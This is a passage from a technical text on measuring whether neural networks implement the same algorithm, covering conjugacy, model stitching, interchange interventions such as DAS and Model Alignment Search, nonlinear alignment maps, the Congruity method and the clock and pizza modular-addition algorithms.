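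The relabelling must also work on new trajectories. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can send any finite list of distinct points to any other list of the same length. So if neither network repeats a state during a run, some such map matches the two runs perfectly, whatever the networks compute. DFORM reduces the risk of such a spurious match by drawing fresh states for every training step. Researchers using a method that fits recorded runs need to set some runs aside for testing.

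### What a failed search proves

If a search finds no good relabelling, the family it searched may not contain one, or the optimisation may have become stuck. One attempt to learn a relabelling between a Van der Pol oscillator and a simple reference system from data alone got the rate at which states return to the loop wrong by 17%. Fixing the reference system's parameters at their true values did not solve the problem, which suggested that the network representing the relabelling was not flexible enough. The same kind of network cannot represent reflections, so it would fail to match the ring counter with its clockwise twin. DFORM includes a linear map partly for this reason.

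To prove that two systems are not conjugate, one must find a property that every conjugacy preserves but that differs between them. Counters modulo 4 and modulo 5 have cycles of different lengths, which no relabelling can change. The number and stability of fixed points can also distinguish systems, as can eigenvalues if relabellings must be smooth. Such properties are difficult to find in a large network. Simulation does not reveal unstable loops, for example, although Chen and colleagues located one in an 18-dimensional system by aligning that system with a two-dimensional template.

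No list of such properties settles every case. Skufca and Bollt (2006), in *Mostly Conjugate*, note that there is generally no easy way to tell whether two systems are conjugate. *Anti-classification results for smooth dynamical systems. Preliminary Report* (2022) proves that, for smooth, invertible update rules in two or more dimensions, no Borel function can assign each system a number so that two systems have equal numbers exactly when they are conjugate. Borel functions are a very broad class that includes all continuous functions and their limits. In five or more dimensions, conjugacy itself is not a Borel relation, which also rules out any Borel distance that is zero for conjugate pairs and positive for all others. *Anti-classification for flows on two-tori* (2025) proves a result like the two-dimensional one for a close relative of the relation that DFORM scores.

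These theorems are about the class of all smooth systems, so they do not rule out complete tests for smaller classes. Complete tests exist for minimal finite automata and, if only linear relabellings are allowed, for linear systems with distinct eigenvalues. To use such a test on a trained network, one would first have to show that the network belongs to the relevant class.

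## Swapping hidden states between models

The measures so far compare recordings or update rules, but we cannot tell from a recording whether a network later uses the states it holds. The ring counter and the last layer of the transformer that recounts all past ticks hold the same ring states. After one tick, both hold $(0,1)$. If we overwrite this with $(-1,0)$, the state for count 2, and send another tick, the ring network outputs 3, while the transformer recounts the two ticks and outputs 2. Overwriting a single state can therefore distinguish two networks that CCA, CKA and DSA can all rate as identical.

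When researchers replace a network's hidden state, they usually take the new state, or part of it, from another run or another model, a method called an interchange intervention. This lets them predict what the network should do next if it uses the state as they suppose.

### Stitching one network into another

Almudévar and Ortega tested functional similarity by stitching, which feeds one network's hidden states through a fitted map $T$, usually affine, into the later layers of another. Both networks stay frozen, and the better the stitched network performs, the more similar the two are supposed to be.

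$T$ can be trained on the correct answers, on the second network's own outputs, or directly on the second network's hidden states. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, consider training on outputs too forgiving, because $T$ can exploit quirks of the later layers. Training on hidden states can be too strict, because it also penalises errors in directions that don't affect the later layers' output.

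The more permissive versions of stitching have produced some odd matches. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu (2022), in *Model Stitching*, had already found that late layers can pass on behaviour successfully no matter how far they are from the receiving layer, so stitching is a poor way to find corresponding layers.

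The noise result is easier to understand if each cluster stands for one class. Suppose we assign a random vector of four numbers to each count from 0 to 3. The four vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so some linear map $T$ sends them to the four ring states, and the ring network then continues counting correctly from any of them. The random vectors only distinguish the counts from one another, and $T$ learns which ring state each vector should map to. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much of this unwanted learning happens in the map.

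Stitching can also work in only one direction. The masked counter from earlier stores two one-hot vectors, one for a random number $r$ and one for the count plus $r$. An affine map can turn any ordinary one-hot state into a masked state with $r = 0$, and the masked counter then continues correctly. No affine map works for every state in the other direction. Such a map scores each count by adding a term that depends on the first vector to a term that depends on the second. Averaged over all 16 combinations of the two vectors, the correct count gets the same score as the count one higher, so the correct count cannot score highest every time.

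Athanasiadis and colleagues look for a different kind of mismatch, in which two networks rely on different cues that always agree in the training images. For example, if every image shows either a red circle or a blue square, one network might classify by colour and the other by shape, and stitching would still succeed. To detect this, the researchers start from noise and adjust it until the first network's hidden state nearly matches its state for a real image. If the first network uses colour, the result might be a red shape that the second does not classify as a circle. They train $T$ on these artificial inputs with the second network's responses as targets, then test it on real images. If the second network responds differently to the artificial inputs than to the real ones, $T$ learns the wrong correspondence and the score drops.

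On image classifiers, this method removed the misleading matches between networks that rely on different cues. It also showed that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching experiments had suggested. The method requires generating inputs by gradient descent, which is harder for text than for images.

### From algorithms to subspaces

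Stitching replaces a whole hidden state. To test whether part of a state plays a particular role, researchers use causal abstraction, which compares the network with an explicit algorithm and requires interventions on both to have matching effects.

Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm computes one variable per pair, "equal" or "unequal", and compares the two. When both variables are "equal", the answer is yes. If we replace the second variable with its value from another input, where the second pair is unequal, the answer should become no. If the network implements this algorithm, replacing some part of its hidden state with the same part from the other input should also change its answer to no.

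Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for that part in a rotated coordinate system. It computes

$$h' = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

$Q$ is the rotation, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. The new state $h'$ combines those coordinates from the source run with all others from the target run. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ until the network's answers after these swaps agree with the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers on new swaps.

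Geiger and colleagues report that when researchers applied this to a network trained on the pairs task, no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm. A rotation of the hidden states did match it, as one would expect of a population code.

### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines DAS with stitching to compare networks directly. Each network $i$ gets its own matrix $Q_i$, a rotation or reflection times a scaling factor. A fixed number of the rotated coordinates form a subspace that the networks share, and the others stay private. To move information from network $j$ into network $i$, the method computes

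$$h_i' = Q_i^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_i\,h_i + D\,Q_j\,h_j\big)$$

and lets network $i$ continue from $h_i'$. If the shared subspace holds everything relevant to behaviour, network $i$ should now produce what network $j$ would have produced next.

Two networks allow four kinds of swap, one in each direction between them and one between two runs of each network. Training averages the loss over all four. The within-network swaps push anything that affects behaviour into the shared subspace, because the part of the hidden state that the target run keeps must not interfere with the part it receives. Grant measures accuracy on held-out swaps and reports the accuracy in the worst direction. Comparing $n$ networks takes $n$ matrices, whereas one-way stitching needs a separate map for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs.

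The two counters show what the within-network swaps add. For a one-hot state $(p_0,p_1,p_2,p_3)$, we can choose rotated coordinates proportional to

$$p_0-p_2, \qquad p_1-p_3, \qquad p_0-p_1+p_2-p_3, \qquad p_0+p_1+p_2+p_3.$$

The first two are the ring code, and the third separates even from odd counts. Ordinary stitching from the ring needs only two dimensions, because the map from $(a,b)$ to $\tfrac12(a,b,-a,-b)$ always puts the largest entry in the right place.

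But suppose the networks share only the first two coordinates, and we move count 1 from one run of the one-hot network into another run of the same network that is at count 0. The third coordinate keeps its old value, so the new state is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, and counts 0, 1 and 2 tie in the decoder. If we also share the third coordinate, matching it to a silent unit in the ring network, all four kinds of swap work. Moving count 1 from the ring network into the one-hot network gives $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34,\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$, and each further tick shifts the largest entry along as usual.

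### Counting in recurrent networks and transformers

Grant trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and two-layer transformers on a longer counting task. Each sequence contains between 1 and 20 objects of three kinds, followed by a trigger. The network must output one response token per object, then an end token. For example, the correct continuation of "object, object, trigger" is two responses and an end token. All networks exceeded 99.99% accuracy. During training, the transformers also saw empty tokens among the objects, so that they could not get the count from the trigger's position alone.

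The swaps acted on a GRU's whole hidden state, on both of an LSTM's state vectors together, and on the transformer's residual stream after the first layer. A trial counted as correct only if every predictable token that followed was right.

Hidden states transferred well between GRUs that differed only in random seed. Transfers between GRUs and transformers had low accuracy, even though their hidden states appeared similar under RSA and CKA. Grant attributes this to the transformers recomputing the count at every step, as earlier work found, instead of updating a stored count.

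This is good evidence that the transformer does not use the tested state as a running memory, but weaker evidence about how well the two codes match. Because Grant reports the worst direction, a transformer whose states do not transfer between two of its own runs will score badly with any partner, whatever the partner's code. A stepwise version of the method swaps the states at every token up to a chosen point. This version can transfer information to a network that recomputes, but it does not test whether one state carries the computation forward.

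RSA also erred in the other direction, giving a low score to the input embeddings of GRUs with different seeds even though swapping those embeddings worked well. Replacing rank correlation with ordinary correlation brought the score close to its maximum, so part of the disagreement came from the choice of correlation measure.

The comparison with stitching followed the same pattern as in the counters. Between GRUs, stitching was almost perfect with a map of rank 2, while DAS and Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions. A stitched state completely replaces the target's state, so the map only has to produce one workable state for each behaviour. The map can also draw on activity that the source network never uses. For example, a network might report only whether a count is even, while two units that don't affect its output hold the complete ring code. We could still stitch it into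 the ring counter with perfect accuracy.

Swaps can also target one variable instead of the whole state, which allows comparisons between networks trained on different tasks. Grant trained other GRUs to respond a number of times equal to the object count modulo 4, or to the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a single number variable in each kind of network, but it transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks than between networks trained on the same task. In GRUs trained on arithmetic, the number of operations remaining matched the count in the object task better than the running total did. Restricting the running total to the same range, 1 to 10, narrowed this gap but did not close it. These GRUs may therefore represent a number they count down differently from a number they calculate with.

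Stepwise swaps gave a less clear result in language models with 1.5 billion parameters. Grant fine-tuned some copies on toxic text and others on non-toxic text. Toxic models matched one another better than they matched non-toxic ones, but non-toxic models matched one another no better than they matched toxic ones, so the method did not cleanly separate the two groups.

### An unrestricted map fits any algorithm

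The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, and under five assumptions, every network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for that task.

For example, suppose a network's hidden state is a copy of two input bits, and its readout rounds both entries and outputs 1 if they differ. Another algorithm for the same task first computes $v$, which is 1 if both bits are on, and then outputs 1 if at least one bit is on and $v$ is 0. The network never computes $v$, but we can relabel its four states as pairs $(v,n)$, where $n$ numbers the inputs from 1 to 4, so that the state $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,4)$.

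If we swap in $v = 0$ from another input, the algorithm still reads two bits that are on, so it outputs 1. In the network, the swap produces the pair $(0,4)$, which belongs to no input, so we can map it back to any unused state with the right output, such as $(0.9, 0)$. We can do the same for every other swap, so the map acts as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers and the interchange accuracy is perfect.

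The theorem's assumptions supply the room for this trick:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
- From every layer, the network can reach every possible output if we choose the hidden state freely.
- The network has units in a suitable order for all the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in every layer.
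- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption. An exact counter violates it, because one tick and five ticks leave the ring network in the same state, and no map, however complicated, can recover the total number of ticks from that state. When a network truly discards information, that alone is enough to rule out some algorithms.

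Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem does not cover networks that fail at the task, but the experiments do. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model must name the recipient. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The alignment maps were invertible neural networks, which can be strongly nonlinear.

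With these maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models had learned nothing about names or giving. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly from the start. With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

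The same pattern appeared in a small feed-forward network trained on the task with two pairs. Linear maps recovered the algorithm's variables in the early layers but not in the third, whereas nonlinear maps recovered them in every layer. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% even before the network was trained. One algorithm, which only copies the first object into its inner variable, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the map was too small to use it, so a perfect map can exist and still be hard to learn.

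For comparisons between models, this means that the claim that two networks implement the same algorithm has little meaning unless we also say which maps we allow. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose them. Even linear maps sometimes gave a higher accuracy than the network achieved on its own, so allowing only linear maps does not fully solve the problem.

### Control and explanation

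Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but are inclined to keep the permissive definition of implementation. If a map exists, we can in principle use it to manipulate the network so that it behaves as the algorithm would after any change to its variables. That is almost everything someone needs if they only want to control one network on a fixed set of inputs. On this view, an elaborate map still establishes implementation but lacks explanatory value.

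We usually observe a small sample of behaviour and want to predict the rest, including behaviour after further training. If a child can judge pairs of shapes and faces by comparing "equal" with "unequal", we expect the child to do the same with pairs of arrows. An algorithm helps us make such predictions only if the network encodes the algorithm's variables in the same way for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing a price with two numbers when the price is in a different currency.

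Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this reply. When they tested the nonlinear maps on sentences with names absent from training, interchange accuracy was low. Their main results already used held-out sentences, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough. The new inputs have to differ in something the algorithm ignores, such as the names. For a pair of counting networks, one could fit the map on sequences of up to ten objects and test it on sequences of twenty.

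This criterion favours simple maps but does not require them to be linear. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in one vector, encoding each symbol's identity by direction and its position by magnitude. When a symbol repeats, both occurrences can lie along the same line, so no rotation gives them separate coordinates. When they wrote, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly. A failure of linear alignment is therefore harder to interpret in small recurrent networks than experience with language models might suggest.

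### Swaps that produce unfamiliar states

The lookup table for two bits relied on $(0.9,0)$, a state the network never enters on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary swaps create such states too. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because its distance from the origin is $r\sqrt2$. Unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, some swap of this kind produces a state outside them. In practice, DAS and two other common kinds of intervention all produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

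Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect on later computation. In the one-hot network, the unfamiliar state $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34,\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$ does not undermine a claim about counting, because the decoder's output depends only on which stored state is nearest.

Other departures produce the expected output through the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden ReLU units that outputs class A if any of them is active. For natural inputs of class A, one of the first two units is active and the third is always off. They added the average difference between the classes to inputs of class B. The output changed to A, but for one of the inputs only the third unit was active. The intervention had used a pathway that plays no part in normal operation, even though the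 result seemed to confirm how the network identifies class A.

Such a pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can trigger a third class, C. The altered state led to class C once the signal exceeded 0.75, whereas no natural state does so below 1. Tests with weaker signals would have missed the difference. This is a reason to run a sequence model for many steps and on varied inputs after a swap, instead of checking only the next output.

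One remedy is to train the alignment so that swapped states resemble natural ones. For each swap, Grant and colleagues average natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the intended values, then penalise the distance between the swapped state and this average. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. On synthetic data, a version of the penalty confined to the relevant subspace cut the mismatch from 0.032 to 0.007. The alignments also transferred better to classes not seen in training. Grant and colleagues caution that a small departure from natural states can still activate a hidden pathway.

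The same idea helps when researchers can record from a network but not alter it, as is often the case with brains. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant treated one GRU as inaccessible. Since training could not intervene on this GRU, it instead pulled each swapped state towards a single recorded state that leads to the intended behaviour. Swaps into the inaccessible network then worked better than with either kind of stitching, though Grant had to alter the network to check this.

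For the two counters, no rotation can remove the penalty, because the part of the one-hot state that separates odd from even counts is not a linear function of the ring state. The only natural one-hot state for count 1 is $(0,1,0,0)$, and the nonlinear relabelling $h$ sends the ring state for count 1 to exactly that state. Restricting the search to rotations excludes the lookup tables behind Sutter and colleagues' theorem, but it also excludes $h$, the only map that lets these conjugate networks exchange states without leaving the states they normally visit.

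## Tests on networks whose algorithms are known

A similarity score of 0.8 means little until we know what scores the same measure gives for pairs of networks known to share an algorithm and for pairs known to use different ones.

Some matches and mismatches are easy to find. Networks with different outputs cannot share an algorithm under any of the relations defined earlier, so a counter modulo 4 and a counter modulo 5 are a known mismatch. Klabunde and colleagues note that when outputs differ, the hidden states must also differ in some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. A network and a copy of it with reordered units are a known match. Even easy pairs can expose a problem. For example, DSA gave a larger distance between the two conjugate counters than between the rings that count modulo 4 and modulo 5. The most useful pairs, which are harder to find, are networks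 with the same outputs but different algorithms and networks with the same algorithm but very different hidden states.

### Benchmarks that use a substitute for the algorithm

Researchers rarely know a trained network's algorithm, so most benchmarks compare similarity scores with something easier to observe. Ding and colleagues used a classifier's accuracy, and Cloos and colleagues used how well a decoder could read a task variable. The decoder could not read that variable well from Cloos and colleagues' synthetic data, even though the CKA was near 1, so a high score needs a separate check that both systems encode the variables the task requires.

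Wu and colleagues, who grouped image models by architecture and training method, rated each measure by how far its scores within families ($w$) exceeded those between families ($b$):

$$d' = \frac{\mu_w - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_b^2)}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the scores and $\sigma^2$ their variance. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the means would misplace about 2.4% of pairs for RSA and 3.6% for soft matching. The silhouette score favoured RSA more clearly, by 0.56 to 0.30. Wu and colleagues also merged the measures into a single graph, strengthening the links that several measures supported. The merged graph separated the families better than any single measure.

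A good result on this benchmark can be a bad sign for a measure meant to compare algorithms, because a measure that responded only to the algorithm would fail whenever two families shared the same one. SVCCA separated flip-flop networks by architecture, although their fixed points suggested that they solved the task in much the same way.

### Comparing sets of implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, defines an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. The implementations of an interpretation are all the networks it describes, and two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. One can therefore compare two models by varying each in ways that preserve its algorithm, then checking whether the two sets of variants can be told apart.

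We have to fix the level of detail in advance. Suppose one large network runs the ring counter and the one-hot counter side by side and averages their outputs. Each counter describes part of what the network does, so the network counts as an implementation of both. Sun and Toneva use this construction to prove that without a fixed level, any two networks with equal outputs would be equivalent.

Their algorithm, Congruity, never needs a description of either interpretation. It works as follows:

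1. Set a tally $s$ to zero, then repeat the next three steps $n$ times.
2. Draw two variants of the first model, $h_1$ and $h_1^*$, and two of the second, $h_2$ and $h_2^*$.
3. Add 1 to $s$ if the hidden states of $h_1$ are at least as close to those of $h_1^*$ as to those of $h_2$.
4. Add 1 to $s$ if the hidden states of $h_2$ are at least as close to those of $h_2^*$ as to those of $h_1$.
5. After the last round, return $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

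The distance in steps 3 and 4 measures how well a linear map turns one set of hidden states into the other, in the worse of the two directions:

$$d_{\text{repr}} = \max\Big(\min_{\|A\|\le 1}\|AH_1 - H_2\|,\ \min_{\|B\|\le 1}\|H_1 - BH_2\|\Big).$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ contain the states from all layers. The maps may shrink states but not enlarge them, so the distance depends on scale.

The top score of 1 corresponds to steps 3 and 4 each succeeding half the time. This happens when both models' variants come from the same set with the same probabilities, because $h_1^*$ and $h_2$ are then two random draws from that set, and each is equally likely to be closer to $h_1$. On average $s$ grows by 1 per round, so $s/n$ and the score both approach 1. If every variant is closest to variants of its own model, both steps always succeed, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

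| Situation | Step 3 succeeds | Step 4 succeeds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants come from the same set | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Variants form two separate, compact groups | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A compact group lies near a widely scattered one | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| All variants of both models have identical states | 100% (ties) | 100% (ties) | 0 |

The last two rows are errors. For the third row, suppose that each model's variants scatter in many random directions around a centre, and that the two centres are 1 apart. The typical distance from the centre is 0.5 for the first model's variants and 2 for the second's. With ordinary distances, two variants of the first model are about 0.71 apart, two variants of the second are about 2.83 apart, and variants of different models are about 2.29 apart. The first model's variants are clearly closer to each other than to the second model's, yet Congruity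 gives the top score. Reporting the two success rates separately would reveal the problem.

The two counters illustrate the last row. Neither has spare units to vary, so each counter's only variant is itself. The distance between their centred states is 1, because no linear map can recover whether the count is odd from the ring counter's states. Both steps always succeed, and the score is 0. But comparing the ring counter with itself also gives 0, because ties count as successes. Congruity therefore requires models with parts that can change without affecting the algorithm.

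### Six programs for one task

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. All six programs decide whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once. Four start by sorting the list. One of these then checks whether neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The two programs that don't start by sorting look for duplicates, since ten different numbers from 1 to 10 must include every number.

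They wrote the programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and compiled each one into a transformer. They then trained 100 more transformers per program so that swapping internal activity between inputs had the same effect in the trained network as in the compiled one. The trained networks had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer, and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 reached at least 96% accuracy.

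Networks that implemented the same program had significantly high congruity. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. If variants tend to be closest to others of the same program, 0.43 means that about 79% of comparisons favoured the same program, and 0.01 means that nearly all did. Whether 0.43 is too high depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms, because the sorting programs share their first step and differ in the rest. Sun and Toneva suggest treating congruity as a matter of degree.

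This is stronger evidence than a benchmark of model families provides, because networks with the same program varied widely in architecture, so the score was not simply reflecting architecture. However, the training tied each network's internal activity to its program. Networks that learn an algorithm without this constraint may encode its variables in more varied ways, and linear maps may fail to relate those encodings.

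### Language models with known circuits

The second test used pretrained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Their task, taken from Sutter and colleagues' experiments, was to name the person who receives something. Earlier circuit analyses had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task. Pythia models of different sizes also share a circuit, but it differs from GPT-2's.

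Sun and Toneva made variants of each model by keeping the attention heads in its circuit and replacing the other heads' outputs with those they produced on a sentence in which the names had swapped roles. They used ten variants per model and 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between families. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than expected.

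The result agrees with the circuit analyses, but any two models here that use different algorithms also come from different families. Congruity may reflect some other difference between GPT-2 and Pythia, such as their training data. Comparing two models from the same family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one, would help to rule this out.

The high scores within families also need an explanation, because variants of one model have the same weights, while models within a family can differ greatly in size. A score of 0.92 means that variants were closer to another variant of their own model than to a variant of the other model in only about 46% or 54% of comparisons. Replacing the unused heads may have changed the hidden states so much that little distinguished the models. Alternatively, one model's variants may have been much more scattered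 than the other's, as in the third row of the table. The combined score does not distinguish these cases.

In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names a word's part of speech from examples in its prompt. Congruity across all tokens was 0.48, higher than between two different sorting programs, so each task needs its own baseline. Scores for articles and prepositions were indistinguishable from this 0.48 baseline, but scores for closing brackets, closing quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation were clearly higher. This fits the idea that predicting such tokens depends mainly on grammar, although nobody knows the true algorithm for either task.

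### Finding the parts that do not matter

Researchers can measure congruity without matching the units, layers or heads of two models, but they must first analyze the inside of each model to find the components outside the circuit, which they then vary.

Finding a smallest possible circuit is computationally intractable in general, but Sun and Toneva point out that they only need to identify individual components whose removal leaves behaviour unchanged, which existing patching methods can do quickly. But components can back each other up. If two heads supply the same signal, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both breaks the algorithm. Individually unimportant components therefore need to be tested together.

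Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level at which Congruity compares models depends entirely on the choice of interventions, and that researchers have studied these interventions surprisingly little. If we vary only a few unused heads, every variant stays close to the original model, so even a small difference between two models separates them. If we allow any change that preserves the output, some variants may run a different algorithm from the original.

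### Bounds on interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva also try to connect similar hidden states with equivalent algorithms mathematically. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be interpretations of circuits $K_1$ and $K_2$. To measure the distance between their sets of implementations, take the implementation in either set that lies farthest from the other set, and measure how far it is from its nearest neighbour there. This is the Hausdorff distance, $d_{\text{interp}}$. The interpretive compression $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. Their upper bound is

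$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2) + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta.$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two networks' hidden states, and $\Delta$ limits how far their outputs differ. The numbers $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ limit the errors of linear maps that predict each network's output from any layer's states and vice versa. The bound also assumes that distances between implementations depend only on activity recoverable from the hidden states with an error of at most $\omega$, and that the first network's architecture allows at least one implementation of $A_2$ whose hidden states meet the same standard.

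Similar hidden states therefore limit how different the algorithms can be, but the limit may be very loose because the terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ remain even if the two networks have identical states and outputs. These terms are zero if each interpretation allows only one implementation, but such an interpretation is hardly an abstraction. They are largest if the interpretation specifies only inputs and outputs and the alignment maps are unrestricted, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. The guarantee is therefore weakest for general descriptions, which are often what people mean by "the same algorithm".

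For the lower bound, suppose that hidden states change by at most $\lambda$ times the change in the circuit, and write $E$ for the sum $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$. Two interpretations can be within $\varepsilon$ of each other only if

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2) - E}{1+\lambda} \le \varepsilon.$$

The lower bound on $\varepsilon$ cannot prove a difference in algorithm from large differences in hidden states, because its numerator is never positive under the same assumptions. One can predict the first network's output from its states, use that prediction as an approximation of the second network's output, and predict the second network's states from it. The errors add up to at most $E$, so $d_{\text{repr}}$ cannot exceed $E$, as a lemma in the paper's appendix confirms. The lower bound is therefore zero or negative, and any distance satisfies it.

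A third result concerns the probability $p$ that step 3 of Congruity succeeds. For any $\varepsilon>0$, it states that

$$p \ge 1 - \Pr[d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_1^*) > \kappa_1+\varepsilon] - \Pr[d_{\text{repr}}(R_1,R_2) < d_{\text{interp}}-\varepsilon].$$

$R_1$ and $R_1^*$ come from two implementations of $A_1$, and $R_2$ comes from one of $A_2$. The formula cannot hold in general. If the interpretations are the same and their hidden states are never more than $\kappa_1$ apart, both probabilities are zero and the formula gives $p \ge 1$, but $p$ is one half by symmetry. The argument works if $d_{\text{interp}}$ is at least $\kappa_1 + 2\varepsilon$, so that the two algorithms are farther apart than implementations of the first are from each other. Support for Congruity therefore comes mainly from its experiments, especially those on the six programs.

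### Clock or pizza

Compiled programs provide known algorithms, but researchers also want examples from ordinary training, and modular addition seemed to supply them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to compute $a+b$ modulo 59 and concluded that the transformers learned at least two different algorithms.

Both begin by placing each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/59$ and represent $a$ by $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one adds hours on a clock face, which gives

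$$(\cos w(a+b),\ \sin w(a+b)).$$

This requires multiplying coordinates of the two inputs, and attention can do that. The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points:

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The average lies inside the circle, in a direction that depends on the sum. A later layer doubles its angle, which requires only an operation like the absolute value. The two algorithms then give a candidate answer $c$ the scores

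$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less confident when the inputs lie far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%; with three, it was 91.4%.

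Zhong and colleagues compared a network with constant attention, which they identified as using the pizza algorithm, with one that had ordinary learnable attention, which they identified as using the clock algorithm. In the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each isolated circle, and the clock formula about 75%. Two further tests separated the networks. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect a score in the same way, and was 0.99 for the first network and 0.33 for the second. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among inputs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its overall variation. It was 0.17 for the first network and 0.85 for the second. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had checked the angle doubling only by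 listing inputs and outputs, without explaining how the layer doubles the angle.

A researcher using geometric measures could call these idealised algorithms unrelated or similar, depending on which hidden states they compared. For a single frequency and all pairs of inputs, CKA and every canonical correlation between the clock's state and the pizza's average are 0. After the pizza algorithm doubles the angle, CKA is 0.81 and both canonical correlations are 0.90.

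### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives a way to recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10 modulo 91. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and adding the evidence from several frequencies singles out one answer.

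A few frequencies are enough. If a network uses $m$ random frequencies to add modulo $n$, McCracken and colleagues prove that the correct answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n=59$, five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer's score, $m$, exceeds every other score by more than $m/10$.

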